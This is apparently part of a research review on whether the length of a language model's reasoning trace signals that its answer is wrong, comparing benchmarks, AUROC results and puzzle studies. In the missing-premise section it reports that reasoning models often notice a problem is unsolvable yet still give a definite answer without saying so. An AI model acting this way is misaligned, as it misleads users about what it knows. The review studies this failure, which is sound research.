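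The model also gave shorter answers in new subjects, but it didn't consistently shorten them more where it was more accurate. Qwen3-8B scored around 70% on the programming benchmark and below 60% on GPQA, a science benchmark, yet it shortened its science answers more. This doesn't rule out that the model decides well when to stop, because the reward targets text after a right answer, and some subjects may have less of that text to remove.

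AdapThink's results are similarly mixed. On GPQA, which has four-option questions where guessing would score 25%, its 7B model improved from 45.6% to 48.4% with 14% fewer tokens, while its 1.5B model fell from 29.4% to 28.3% with 27% fewer. The 1.5B model shortened its reasoning more even though it was usually wrong, the opposite of what its training reward favored on mathematics. However, more reasoning might not have helped it on the GPQA questions.

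## Measurements of trace length against correctness

The training experiments mostly report average trace lengths for whole benchmarks. These averages can show that a model writes more on olympiad problems than on grade-school ones, but not whether an answer is more likely to be wrong when its trace is long. To test this, researchers use AUROC to measure how well trace length separates right answers from wrong ones, treating a shorter trace as a sign of a right answer.

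### Length before and after reasoning training

*Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for length as an uncertainty signal. It tests four 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, all built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, on 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets. Eight datasets are multiple-choice. Seven of these cover medicine, science and general knowledge. In the eighth, Folktexts, the model predicts from census details whether a person's income is above a threshold. The other two, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, contain factual questions with short free-form answers.

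The models also stated their confidence in a different form for each of three prompts: a phrase such as "highly likely", a number from 0 to 100, and five guesses with a probability for each. The table gives the average AUROC over all ten datasets and three prompts.

| Model | Reasoning training | Length | Stated confidence | Both added together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 0.601 | 0.685 | 0.684 |
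| R1-Distill | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1's traces | 0.672 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| Skywork-OR1 | R1-Distill plus reinforcement learning | 0.715 | 0.726 | 0.756 |
| iw-SFT | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1's traces | 0.732 | 0.725 | 0.762 |
| OpenThinker2 | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1's traces | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.772 |

Trace length scores 0.07 to 0.14 higher as a signal of correctness in the reasoning models than in the ordinary one, which makes it about as good a signal as stated confidence. It scored 0.67 and 0.62 in two 7B reasoning models, compared with 0.57 in the ordinary 7B model.

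Devic and colleagues combined trace length and stated confidence by rescaling each to the same mean and spread and adding them. The sum outperformed both individual signals in 110 of 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. On average it scored about 0.03 higher than the better single signal, so length must carry some information that stated confidence lacks.

The researchers prompted the models to assess their confidence inside the trace, which could have made traces longer when they expressed doubt. But the result barely changed when the researchers asked only for an answer. For example, the AUROC of length for OpenThinker2 went from 0.738 to 0.735.

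Length already had an AUROC of 0.60 in the ordinary model, and 0.76 on TriviaQA with the five-guess prompt, so Devic and colleagues overstate their result when they claim that the signal is absent before reasoning training. They also capped responses at 4,096 tokens, which may have made length look more predictive in the reasoning models, because a response cut off before it reaches an answer is both long and wrong.

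### The contribution of reinforcement learning

Of these models, only Skywork-OR1 was itself trained with reinforcement learning. The others learned to reason by imitating traces from a model that was, so their results show the effects of that imitation. The developers of OpenThinker2 also used trace length as a proxy for difficulty when choosing training examples, and Devic and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why length predicts correctness so well for that model.

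Skywork-OR1 is R1-Distill with reinforcement learning added, so comparing the two models is more informative than the averages suggest. The AUROC of trace length as a predictor of correctness rose from 0.672 in R1-Distill to 0.715 in Skywork-OR1. Skywork-OR1's developers had removed GRPO's division by response length, which creates a bias toward long wrong answers, so that bias can't have directly caused the rise.

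Devic and colleagues also tested the effect of the length bias. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on competition mathematics with ordinary GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, the variant without the bias, and compared the two models after 192 steps. The average AUROC of length on the ten datasets rose from 0.558 before training to 0.585 with GRPO and 0.591 with Dr. GRPO, so it improved even without the bias.

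However, the improvement was small to begin with. About 70% of the rise under Dr. GRPO came from the two trivia datasets. On TriviaQA, the AUROC rose from 0.538 to 0.683. On NonambigQA, it rose from 0.434, where longer responses were more often right, to 0.516, which is close to guessing. It fell on MedQA, from 0.599 to 0.584, and on Folktexts, from 0.667 to 0.628. With 1,000 questions per dataset, each of these figures has a standard error of about 0.02, so several of the smaller changes could be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that length can predict errors without the length bias, but it only weakly supports the claim that a short run of reinforcement learning creates a strong signal.

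None of these models was trained with a reward for brevity. Devic and colleagues excluded models trained to control their length, so their results may not apply to the adaptive models in the earlier experiments. Rakotonirina and colleagues provide a partial check. They compared several methods for shortening Qwen3-8B's reasoning and found that wrong answers still tended to have longer traces than right ones on all three datasets.

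### Length without reasoning training

If reasoning training is what makes trace length predict correctness, length should be a poor predictor in models without that training. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found no such difference between models with and without reasoning training on MATH500, although he had written down a prediction that there would be one before running the analysis.

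His study used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with thinking switched on or off. Both modes use the same weights, so a difference between them can't come from training data or model size. He added two Olmo-3-Think models, which always reason, and two Gemma-3 models, which he says have had no reasoning training. Counting each Qwen3 mode separately, there were eight models, and each answered 1,171 problems eight times with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

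The table gives the AUROC of response length. The last column comes from subtracting the drop that Althoubi reports from the MATH500 score.

| Model | Reasoning | MATH500 | Four other benchmarks, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | No | 0.929 | 0.709 |
| Gemma-3-12B | No | 0.893 | 0.713 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | Yes | 0.897 | 0.736 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | Yes | 0.857 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 0.868 | 0.739 |
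| Qwen3-8B | Off | 0.838 | 0.727 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 0.865 | 0.754 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 0.854 | 0.727 |

Length can predict errors well without reasoning training. On MATH500, the four reasoning models average 0.872 and the other four average 0.878, and a Gemma model has the highest score.

The comparison is less one-sided than the averages suggest, though. Only the Gemma models had no reasoning training, because Qwen3 with thinking off still uses weights trained for reasoning. Within each Qwen3 pair, length was a slightly better signal with thinking on, by 0.030 and 0.011. On the four other benchmarks, the reasoning models average 0.752 and the rest 0.719, with the two Gemma models last. Devic and colleagues found the same ordering, but the gap here is less than half the smallest they found at 32B.

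Length was a weaker signal outside MATH500 for all eight models, by between 0.079 and 0.220. Althoubi calls it the least portable of the signals he measured. "Out of domain" here means outside MATH500, the benchmark on which he fitted his other signals before testing them elsewhere. A token count needs no fitting, and nothing suggests that the other benchmarks were less familiar to the models.

Pooling answers from different subjects probably accounts for part of the drop. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B averaged about 16,000 tokens on AIME problems and got 72% of them right. It averaged about 4,900 tokens on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. When all these answers are ranked together by length, many right AIME answers rank as less trustworthy than wrong MMLU-Pro ones. A user who set one token limit for every subject would misjudge answers in the same way.

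### Answer format and written working

Althoubi thinks that both sets of results are correct and that they differ because of answer format. In his data, the AUROC of length is 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Devic and colleagues used mostly multiple-choice questions, on which the AUROC for their 32B reasoning models was between about 0.55 and 0.83. Althoubi argues that response length hardly varies on multiple-choice questions, but varies widely in competition mathematics and increases with difficulty.

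Multiple choice also limits every signal, because some right answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction $K$ of the questions and guesses on the rest, with a chance $c$ of guessing right. Its accuracy is $a = K + (1-K)c$, so $K = (a-c)/(1-c)$. A perfect signal could separate known answers from wrong ones, but nothing in the model's output separates a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi derives the highest possible AUROC as

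$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

Gemma-3-12B gets 38.6% of its usable answers right on GPQA, where questions have four options. If it guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, it knows only 18% of the answers, and no signal could score above 0.735. Guessing matters much less on MMLU-Pro, where questions have ten options and the highest possible score is at least 0.98 for all eight models. Guessing therefore can't explain why trace length never scored above 0.80 there.

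The format explanation also fits poorly with TriviaQA, which asks for free answers. With the phrase and number prompts, length scored 0.61 for the ordinary Qwen2.5 model and between 0.73 and 0.85 for the reasoning models. The amount of working the model writes may be a better explanation. A model without reasoning training answers a trivia question in a few words or sentences, and small differences in length may depend only on phrasing. On mathematics, such a model writes out its steps. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B still averaged 1,200 tokens on MATH500 and about 5,000 on AIME, so it was reasoning in the answer, as AdaptThink's models did after an empty trace.

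On this account, reasoning training makes trace length informative about correctness on trivia and medical questions because it gets models to write out reasoning where they previously wrote none. This could happen without any change in how well the models can tell that they are likely to be wrong.

The studies also graded answers differently. Devic and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and a judge biased against long answers would make length seem to predict correctness better than it does. Althoubi used exact matching, which avoids this problem on the mathematics sets.

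### Holding difficulty fixed

Trace length may have a high AUROC on questions of mixed difficulty only because harder questions get longer traces. To check this, Devic and colleagues tested OpenThinker2 on 10,000 problems from DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems rated by difficulty. Length predicted errors better than chance among problems with the same rating, including the hardest.

GPT-4o rated the problems' difficulty, according to the main text (an appendix names Claude instead). The ratings don't measure how often OpenThinker2 fails, so one rating level can mix problems it usually solves with problems it usually fails. The control rules out rated difficulty as the whole explanation, but not difficulty for OpenThinker2.

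In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) compared responses to the same question, which holds the question's difficulty constant. They sampled 20 responses per question from four reasoning models and measured accuracy for the shortest, the longest and a random one, leaving out responses whose reasoning never finished. The mathematics figures are averages over three competition sets of 30 problems each.

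| Model | Math, shortest | Math, random | Math, longest | GPQA, shortest | GPQA, random | GPQA, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron, 49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% | 69.1% | 65.1% | 57.6% |
| R1-Distill, 32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% | 64.7% | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| QwQ, 32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% | 64.7% | 63.7% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% | 75.8% | 76.2% | 63.1% |

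An unusually long trace is stronger evidence of a wrong answer than an unusually short one is of a correct answer. The longest response was less accurate than a random one for every model on every benchmark, but the shortest was no more accurate than a random one in four of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. With only 90 mathematics problems, a gain of two points could also easily be due to chance.

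*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) supports this reading. It compares the length of each response with the average length of correct responses to the same question. On questions the model sometimes solves, accuracy peaks at or slightly below that average and falls for shorter or longer responses. On questions it nearly always solves or nearly always fails, length makes little difference to accuracy.

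Models still produce longer traces on harder questions. Hassid and colleagues divided the mathematics problems into three equal groups by each model's success rate. The R1-Distill results show both patterns.

| Problems for R1-Distill | Right answers, average tokens | Wrong answers, average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4,900 | 13,700 |
| Medium | 10,900 | 17,300 |
| Hard | 14,400 | 15,800 |

Among problems of similar difficulty, right answers are shorter on average than wrong ones. But right answers to hard problems are longer on average than wrong answers to easy ones, so a token count indicates little about correctness unless it is compared with the usual length for that question.

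The difference in trace length between right and wrong answers also shrinks on hard problems, and on the hardest third of GPQA it disappears or reverses. R1-Distill averaged 8,300 tokens for right answers there and 7,800 for wrong ones. Lucky guesses may partly explain this. Devic and colleagues likewise found that both length and stated confidence predicted correctness less well where accuracy was low, so length is least useful on hard questions, where a warning of a wrong answer would matter most.

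Comparing responses to the same question controls for difficulty, but it also holds constant anything the model could tell about its chances from the question alone, since all 20 responses start from the same question and weights. Differences in length must therefore arise as the model writes. The model could be responding to signs of failure, or an early mistake could simply create extra work. The result is evidence about when models stop, but it doesn't show whether they correctly judge their chances on a question before they start.

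### Forking tokens

Devic and colleagues looked for the cause in particular words. Before each token, a model assigns a probability $p_i$ to every possible next token. The entropy of these probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

is zero when the next token is certain and grows as the choice becomes more open. A forking token is one that tends to appear where entropy is high, so the text could easily have gone another way. An even choice among three tokens has an entropy of 1.10. In Skywork-OR1, "maybe" appears at an average entropy of 1.16 and "wait" at 1.19.

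For each dataset, Devic and colleagues counted how often the 50 highest-entropy tokens appeared in each trace. This count predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.738 for OpenThinker2, compared with 0.728 for length in the same runs. For Skywork-OR1, the figures were 0.699 and 0.693. Counting only the word "maybe" did about as well as length on several datasets. Devic and colleagues conclude that these high-entropy "forking" tokens are a key reason why length predicts correctness, and they describe the model's use of them as an expression of its uncertainty.

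A simpler explanation is that longer texts contain more of most words. The count of high-entropy words and the length had a median rank correlation well above 0.8, and adding the count to the length raised OpenThinker2's AUROC only to 0.739. High entropy also means uncertainty about the next word, not necessarily about the answer. For example, Skywork-OR1's top 50 high-entropy words include "Yeah", "Also" and "outline".

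Devic and colleagues also tried a fixed list of six markers ("maybe", "perhaps", "possibly", "considering", "however" and "or"), which again performed about as well as length. The search pattern printed for "or" would also match the end of "for" and "doctor", which makes the total marker count even more like a plain measure of length.

Althoubi tested whether counts of hedging expressions predict correctness independently of trace length. On MATH500, the count had an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B. This fell to 0.474 after he removed the part of the count that length could predict. Dividing the count by length instead gave 0.611. He concludes that hedge counts are a proxy for length.

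That conclusion assumes that hedging doesn't itself make traces longer. If an uncertain model writes "maybe", and each "maybe" opens another line of reasoning, then uncertainty lengthens the trace through the hedges. Controlling for length would then remove the effect of uncertainty as well. The same numbers would appear if long problems only gave the model more chances to write "maybe".

Other evidence suggests that a trace's wording carries a little information about correctness beyond its length. Hassid and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "however" and "hmm". In almost every comparison, they found fewer of these words in right answers than in wrong ones of similar length. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) finds that, at a given length, hedges are denser in wrong answers than in right ones on one of two sets of tasks, but finds no significant difference on the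 other.

### Using length to decide which answers to check

Ranking questions by trace length can help catch errors even when the ranking is imperfect. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) examines a system that sends questions with long traces to a human expert. For Qwen3-235B, sending 7.5% of questions to the expert cut the error rate from 3% to 1%. In a set of 1,000 questions, about 20 of the 30 errors would be among the 75 sent. The system also improved accuracy for DeepSeek-R1 but not for OpenAI's o3, although o3's accuracy also fell at high token counts.

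The o3 result is a reason not to assume that the signal exists in every commercial model. It also matters because outsiders have few signals for OpenAI's models besides the token count.

*DyCon* (2026) groups responses by length and finds that groups with longer responses generally have lower accuracy, but averaging within groups hides most of the variation between single responses. *U-Space* (2026) compares the full length distributions of right and wrong answers in three models and finds that they overlap substantially. It treats length as useful in aggregate but not sufficient to judge a single answer.

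### Testing one model's length on another model's errors

None of these measurements shows whether trace length reflects something specific to the model that produced it. A question can draw long traces and frequent errors from every model. In that case, model B's trace length would predict model A's errors about as well as A's own length does, and length would carry information about the question rather than about A. If A's own length predicted A's errors better, especially on questions where the two models differ, that would be evidence of something specific to A.

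Nobody appears to have published this comparison for trace length, but similar comparisons exist for other signals. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, which suggests that a stronger predictor matters more than access to one's own knowledge. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares classifiers trained on a model's own activations with those trained on another model's. Where a model's own activations had an advantage, that model was also better at predicting its peers, so the advantage may just reflect better representations.

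*Masked by Consensus* also identifies a flaw in the simple version of the test. Models often fail on the same questions, so a signal about B's errors will predict many of A's. Suppose A and B are both right on 100 questions, both wrong on 60, and each the only one right on another 20, and that each model writes a long trace exactly when it is wrong. A's trace length then predicts A's errors perfectly, but B's still scores 0.79 on them, even though it depends only on whether B is wrong. On the 40 questions where only one model is right, A's length scores 1 and B's scores 0. If both lengths instead depended on the difficulty of the question, they would score the same on those 40.

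Results on tasks other than predicting correctness are more favorable to self-knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanation of an answer helps others predict what the model will do. The model's own explanations helped more than those from a model of a different family that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. However, the test covers only what models write about their behavior, and a model could have such knowledge without using it to set the length of its reasoning.

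The test for length would need no new model runs, because Althoubi's supplementary records contain the length and grade of all 74,944 responses, from three model families that answered the same problems. A stricter version could use the same records to test whether the length of one response predicts whether the same model's other seven responses to the problem are right. An accidental mistake lengthens only the trace in which it happens, so if a model's own length still had an advantage over other models' lengths, it would have to come from how that model generally handles the question.

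## Tests on problems whose difficulty is known

A success rate measures how hard a problem is for one model, and researchers usually calculate it from the same responses whose length they are studying. Puzzles avoid this circularity. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle has a fixed minimum number of moves, so researchers can compare trace length with the work required. They can also remove a fact needed to answer a question. Like the earlier question about an official's birthday, such a question separates uncertainty from the value of thinking, because the model should be uncertain but can't find the answer by thinking longer.

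### Mazes with a known amount of search

The claim that trace length reflects closeness to the training data comes from Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?* They trained a 380-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind language models, from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. It learned by copying the working of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* gives each cell $n$ a score

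$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the distance left, which here ignores walls. The algorithm always explores the cell with the lowest score next. The training traces logged every cell that A* added to its list or explored, so the length of the log is an exact measure of the search each maze needs.

The model was trained on 500,000 mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two cells. It found valid paths through 80% of 1,000 new mazes of this kind, and its trace lengths visibly followed those of A*. On mazes from other generators, the two lengths matched much less closely, and on one type they didn't match at all. The model did worst on grids with no walls, solving only 5 of 100. On some of the easiest of these, it wrote up to the 32,000-token limit without finding a path.

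Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on a problem's distance from the training data, not on the computation it needs. Their scatter plots support only the narrower claim that length stops following search effort on unfamiliar mazes. They don't measure distance from the training data, so they can't show that length depends on it. Even on an empty grid, A* may explore many cells, because all the direct routes to the goal are equally long and many cells tie for the lowest score. The training mazes never had more than one route to the same place.

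The bigger problem for this report's question is that the model was trained only to imitate traces, without reinforcement learning, so no reward connected the length of its traces with its chance of success. Imitation alone explains why its traces were about the right length on familiar mazes.

The result doesn't count strongly against the uncertainty view either. A model that fails 95% of empty grids has good reason to be unsure about them, so that view would also predict very long traces there. Familiarity and the error rate changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A better test would use a kind of maze that is unfamiliar to the model but that it nearly always solves.

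### Puzzles of increasing size

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models that had been trained with reinforcement learning. They gave the models four puzzles and gradually increased the size of each. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of $n$ disks to another peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves with $n$ checkers of each color. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there.

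The researchers measured accuracy and reasoning tokens for DeepSeek-R1, a 32B model distilled from it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two settings of OpenAI's o3-mini. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and eventually reached almost zero. Reasoning tokens rose with puzzle size at first, then began to fall near the size at which accuracy collapsed, although the models were mostly well below their token limit. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude.

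Move counts are useful for comparing difficulty only within one puzzle. Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. River Crossing has tighter rules, but at this size there is little to search. Three pairs and a boat have at most 128 arrangements by the formula in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), and many of those are unsafe. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and so seldom appeared in the models' training data. Palod and colleagues favor the same explanation, but neither team could check it against a commercial model's training data.

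### Output limits and impossible crossings

The study soon drew objections, and one was plainly right. The original experiments included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that with a boat for $k$ people, where $k$ is 3 or less, the puzzle is solvable only for up to $2k-1$ pairs. The limit for a boat of three is five pairs, so the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles.

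Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, made the same point and added that the models had correctly recognized these puzzles as unsolvable. If so, a short trace would be a sign of good judgment, but Lawsen gives no transcripts or counts to support the claim.

Lawsen's other main objection concerns output limits. In another user's replication, a model working on the Tower of Hanoi wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". At about 10 tokens per move, the 12-disk solution is the longest that fits within a 64,000-token limit. But most of the models failed before nine disks, as Lawsen acknowledges, so the limit itself can't have caused those failures. Lawsen now suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have.

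The revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* drops the impossible river crossings and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. It argues that the mistakes come too early for the revised explanation to be right. A model that was only saving space would have given a correct but incomplete list of moves, but with eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first wrong move came at around move 40. Shojaee and colleagues also reran DeepSeek-R1 with random sampling switched off, and its accuracy still collapsed.

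Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of the 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm conclusions. This fits with the Apple researchers' finding that models failed at about the same puzzle sizes even when the prompt included the solution method. The models seem to know the method but to fail at carrying it out over many steps.

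### Giving up when reasoning has little value

A fall in effort near the point of failure may be a breakdown or a sensible response to poor odds, like skipping the trace on the hopeless olympiad problem earlier. Suppose a model gets each Tower of Hanoi move right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake. Each move takes 10 tokens, and each token carries a penalty of 0.00001 of the reward for a correct answer.

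| Disks | Moves | Chance that every move is right | Token charge | Expected reward for writing the moves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73.2% | 0.003 | 0.729 |
| 7 | 127 | 27.9% | 0.013 | 0.266 |
| 8 | 255 | 7.7% | 0.026 | 0.052 |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 0.051 | −0.045 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 0.102 | −0.102 |

The best policy works through every move up to eight disks and gives up at nine. Its token use rises with puzzle size and then drops, as in the Apple experiments. It could decide when to quit from the number of disks in the prompt, without any sense of how a particular attempt was going.

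Some evidence suggests that reasoning had little value on the largest puzzles. The Apple team compared models with and without thinking at equal token budgets, counting a puzzle as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. On the largest puzzles, both failed at every budget. But making several attempts doesn't test whether one longer trace would have succeeded. If a model solved more of these puzzles when forced to keep reasoning, that would show it had been stopping too early.

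DeepSeek-R1 showed the same decline, which is harder to explain this way. The reward described in its developers' paper doesn't penalize token use, so giving up would not have increased the reward. Perhaps its training included few long solutions to very large puzzles.

A model that gives up because it expects to fail should also be able to admit it. The Apple study can't show how often models did so, because the researchers analyzed only responses in the requested format, which included a list of moves. That filter could have removed responses in which a model declined to try.

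All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and those of late 2026 are far more capable. Lawsen's test included some slightly newer models, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, but it used a single puzzle size, so it doesn't show how their effort changes as puzzles grow. If newer models solve every size in the original study, researchers would need larger puzzles to find out whether the models' reasoning still gets shorter near the point of failure.

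### Questions with a missing premise

Giving up is the right choice when a problem can't be answered. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed one necessary number from each of 582 GSM8K word problems. In one, James runs three 60-meter sprints several times a week, and the model must find his weekly total without knowing how many days he runs. The models chose how long to reason, and GPT-4o judged whether each response pointed out the missing information and declined to answer.

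| Model | Reasoning model | Average tokens, intact problems | Average tokens, number missing | Declined when the number was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | No | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| o1 | Yes | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| R1-Distill, 32B | Yes | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

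The reasoning models wrote between 2.4 and 4.4 times as much when a number was missing, while the ordinary models wrote slightly less. This is some of the best evidence that trace length responds to something like uncertainty. The two versions of a problem have the same topic and nearly the same wording, and the flawed one has fewer numbers to work with. A policy that gave long traces to certain kinds of problem would have given both versions traces of similar length. The result is also hard to reconcile with a policy that reasons only when it helps, because once the model has noticed the gap, further reasoning can't help.

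Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o check each step of the reasoning traces for signs that the model suspected the problem was unsolvable. Such a sign appeared in 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses, on average at about the second step, but the responses went on for an average of 54 steps. The model declined to answer only 16.5% of the time, so at least 79% of its responses showed suspicion but still gave an answer. In Nelson and Narens's terms, this looks like monitoring with poor control. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly argues that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to report it.

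However, these suspicion rates cover only the flawed problems. Reasoning models' output often expresses doubt about sound problems too, so some of this doubt may be routine.

Another explanation doesn't require the model to estimate its error. If a model tends to stop once an answer passes its checks, it has no point at which to stop on a problem without an answer. In the traces, the model repeatedly rereads the question, guesses what the user meant, rejects the guess and starts again. On this explanation, the reasoning is long because the search can't finish. This is close to the by-product view, although the model must still notice that each attempt has failed.

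A small training experiment suggests that a model can pick up the habit easily. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model, on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to formulas with undefined variables. On GSM8K, it then wrote more overall and declined to answer less often. It also wrote more for flawed problems than for intact ones, which it hadn't done before. Fifty examples seem too few to teach a model to estimate its own errors, but they might be enough to teach it a style of writing, or to link the length of its traces to a signal it already had.

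Training rewards may explain why models that doubt a problem can be solved so rarely say so. If every training problem has an answer, replying "this can't be solved" always scores zero, while a guess is sometimes right. AdaptThink's bonus for skipping the reasoning trace wouldn't fix this, because a guess made without a trace would earn the bonus too.

### Reasoning training and the willingness to decline

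*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this failure extends beyond mathematics. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises, questions about recent events and medical cases with details left out. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model declines, points out the problem or expresses uncertainty. A small language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

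Two models with added reasoning training, s1.1 and a 70B distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, declined to answer 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they started from. Both learned from written examples, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 gives more direct evidence, because its developers released a copy after each stage of training. The model declined less often after the last stage, reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding models for clear-cut right answers teaches them to give definite ones.

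The researchers also varied how much the models could reason by cutting off their traces at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens. As the limit rose, s1.1 got more answerable questions right, but it abstained about as often on one mathematics set and less often on another. The distilled model did much the same, and results for o1 were mixed. Because the researchers set the limits, this test can't show what length the models would have chosen. In Fan and colleagues' tests, s1.1 averaged 5,024 tokens on word problems with a missing number, so even the highest limit here probably interrupted many traces.

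*AbstentionBench* also provides evidence about routine doubt. Giving the judge the reasoning traces as well as the answers led it to detect more expressions of uncertainty, but also to flag more answerable questions, particularly for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticize its own work. Doubt in a trace is therefore an informative but noisy sign that a question can't be answered. A system prompt describing when to decline raised abstention without adding many false alarms, so part of the problem is that models don't act on what they can detect unless told to.

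### When the prompt sets the amount of reasoning

*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) set how much models reasoned and measured whether they still recognized that a question had no determinate answer. The 31 test questions included one-off political forecasts, questions about invented terms and strategic choices against unknown opponents. Another 14 questions, on arithmetic and simple probability, had definite answers. Seven models answered every question five times under each of five prompts, giving 7,875 responses.

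| Instruction in the prompt | Recognized that the answer was indeterminate |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 77.1% |
| Three steps or fewer | 66.5% |
| About seven steps | 64.7% |
| About 15 steps | 64.4% |
| Step by step, with no number given | 62.1% |

Accuracy on the questions with definite answers fell by only 1.7 points when the prompt asked for reasoning, so long responses weren't simply worse. But the decline in the table wasn't steady. More than two-thirds of it came between answering directly and reasoning in up to three steps, and going from seven steps to 15 made almost no difference. The lowest score came from a prompt that set no number of steps and told the model to finish when it had "reached a conclusion", which may itself suggest that there is one to reach. The questions with definite answers can't rule out this effect, because they do have a conclusion to reach.

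The scoring is also debatable. One question in the benchmark asks for the best opening move in a repeated game against a partner whose strategy is unknown. A model that reasons through the question could reasonably choose to cooperate, but the benchmark accepts only "cannot be determined". Some of the decline could come from models switching from that cautious answer to a defensible choice.

The effect also varied by model. It was large in three Qwen models, uncertain in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 individually, and reversed in the small Phi-3.5. None of the seven models was a specialized reasoning model. The main test, which Bogdan had registered in advance, passed. In a stricter version that let the effect differ between questions, the probability of harm was 93.5%, just short of the 95% threshold.

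The experiment shows that asking for reasoning can make models overcommit. Because the prompts assigned the length, it doesn't show whether a model free to choose would reason more or less on such questions. Bogdan also counted the steps that models actually wrote, which is closer to a chosen length. By that measure the relationship reversed, and responses to indeterminate questions were more often right when they had more steps. He warns against reading this as a benefit of reasoning, since a model's step count depends partly on how the attempt is going. That dependence is relevant to self-knowledge, but the relationship reversed again when he counted paragraphs instead of sentences, so these data can't settle whether longer responses are right more or less often.

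## Comparisons with human thinking time

The time people take to solve a problem is another measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the model. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) compares people's response times with models' trace lengths on the same problems. The problems come from seven tasks, ranging from simple arithmetic to ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid.

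In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) report that the correlation between DeepSeek-R1's trace length and human time averaged 0.57 among problems within a task, so human time accounts for about a third of the variation in length within a task. The correlation across task averages was 0.97, but that figure rests on only seven tasks. Arithmetic took the least effort and ARC the most for both people and models.

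In MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, Evelina Fedorenko, who led the research, called the convergence striking because developers don't care whether their models solve problems the way people do. She and de Varda concluded that the models resemble human thinkers in this one respect, but not that they recreate human intelligence. Neither claim is about whether a model knows when it is likely to be wrong.

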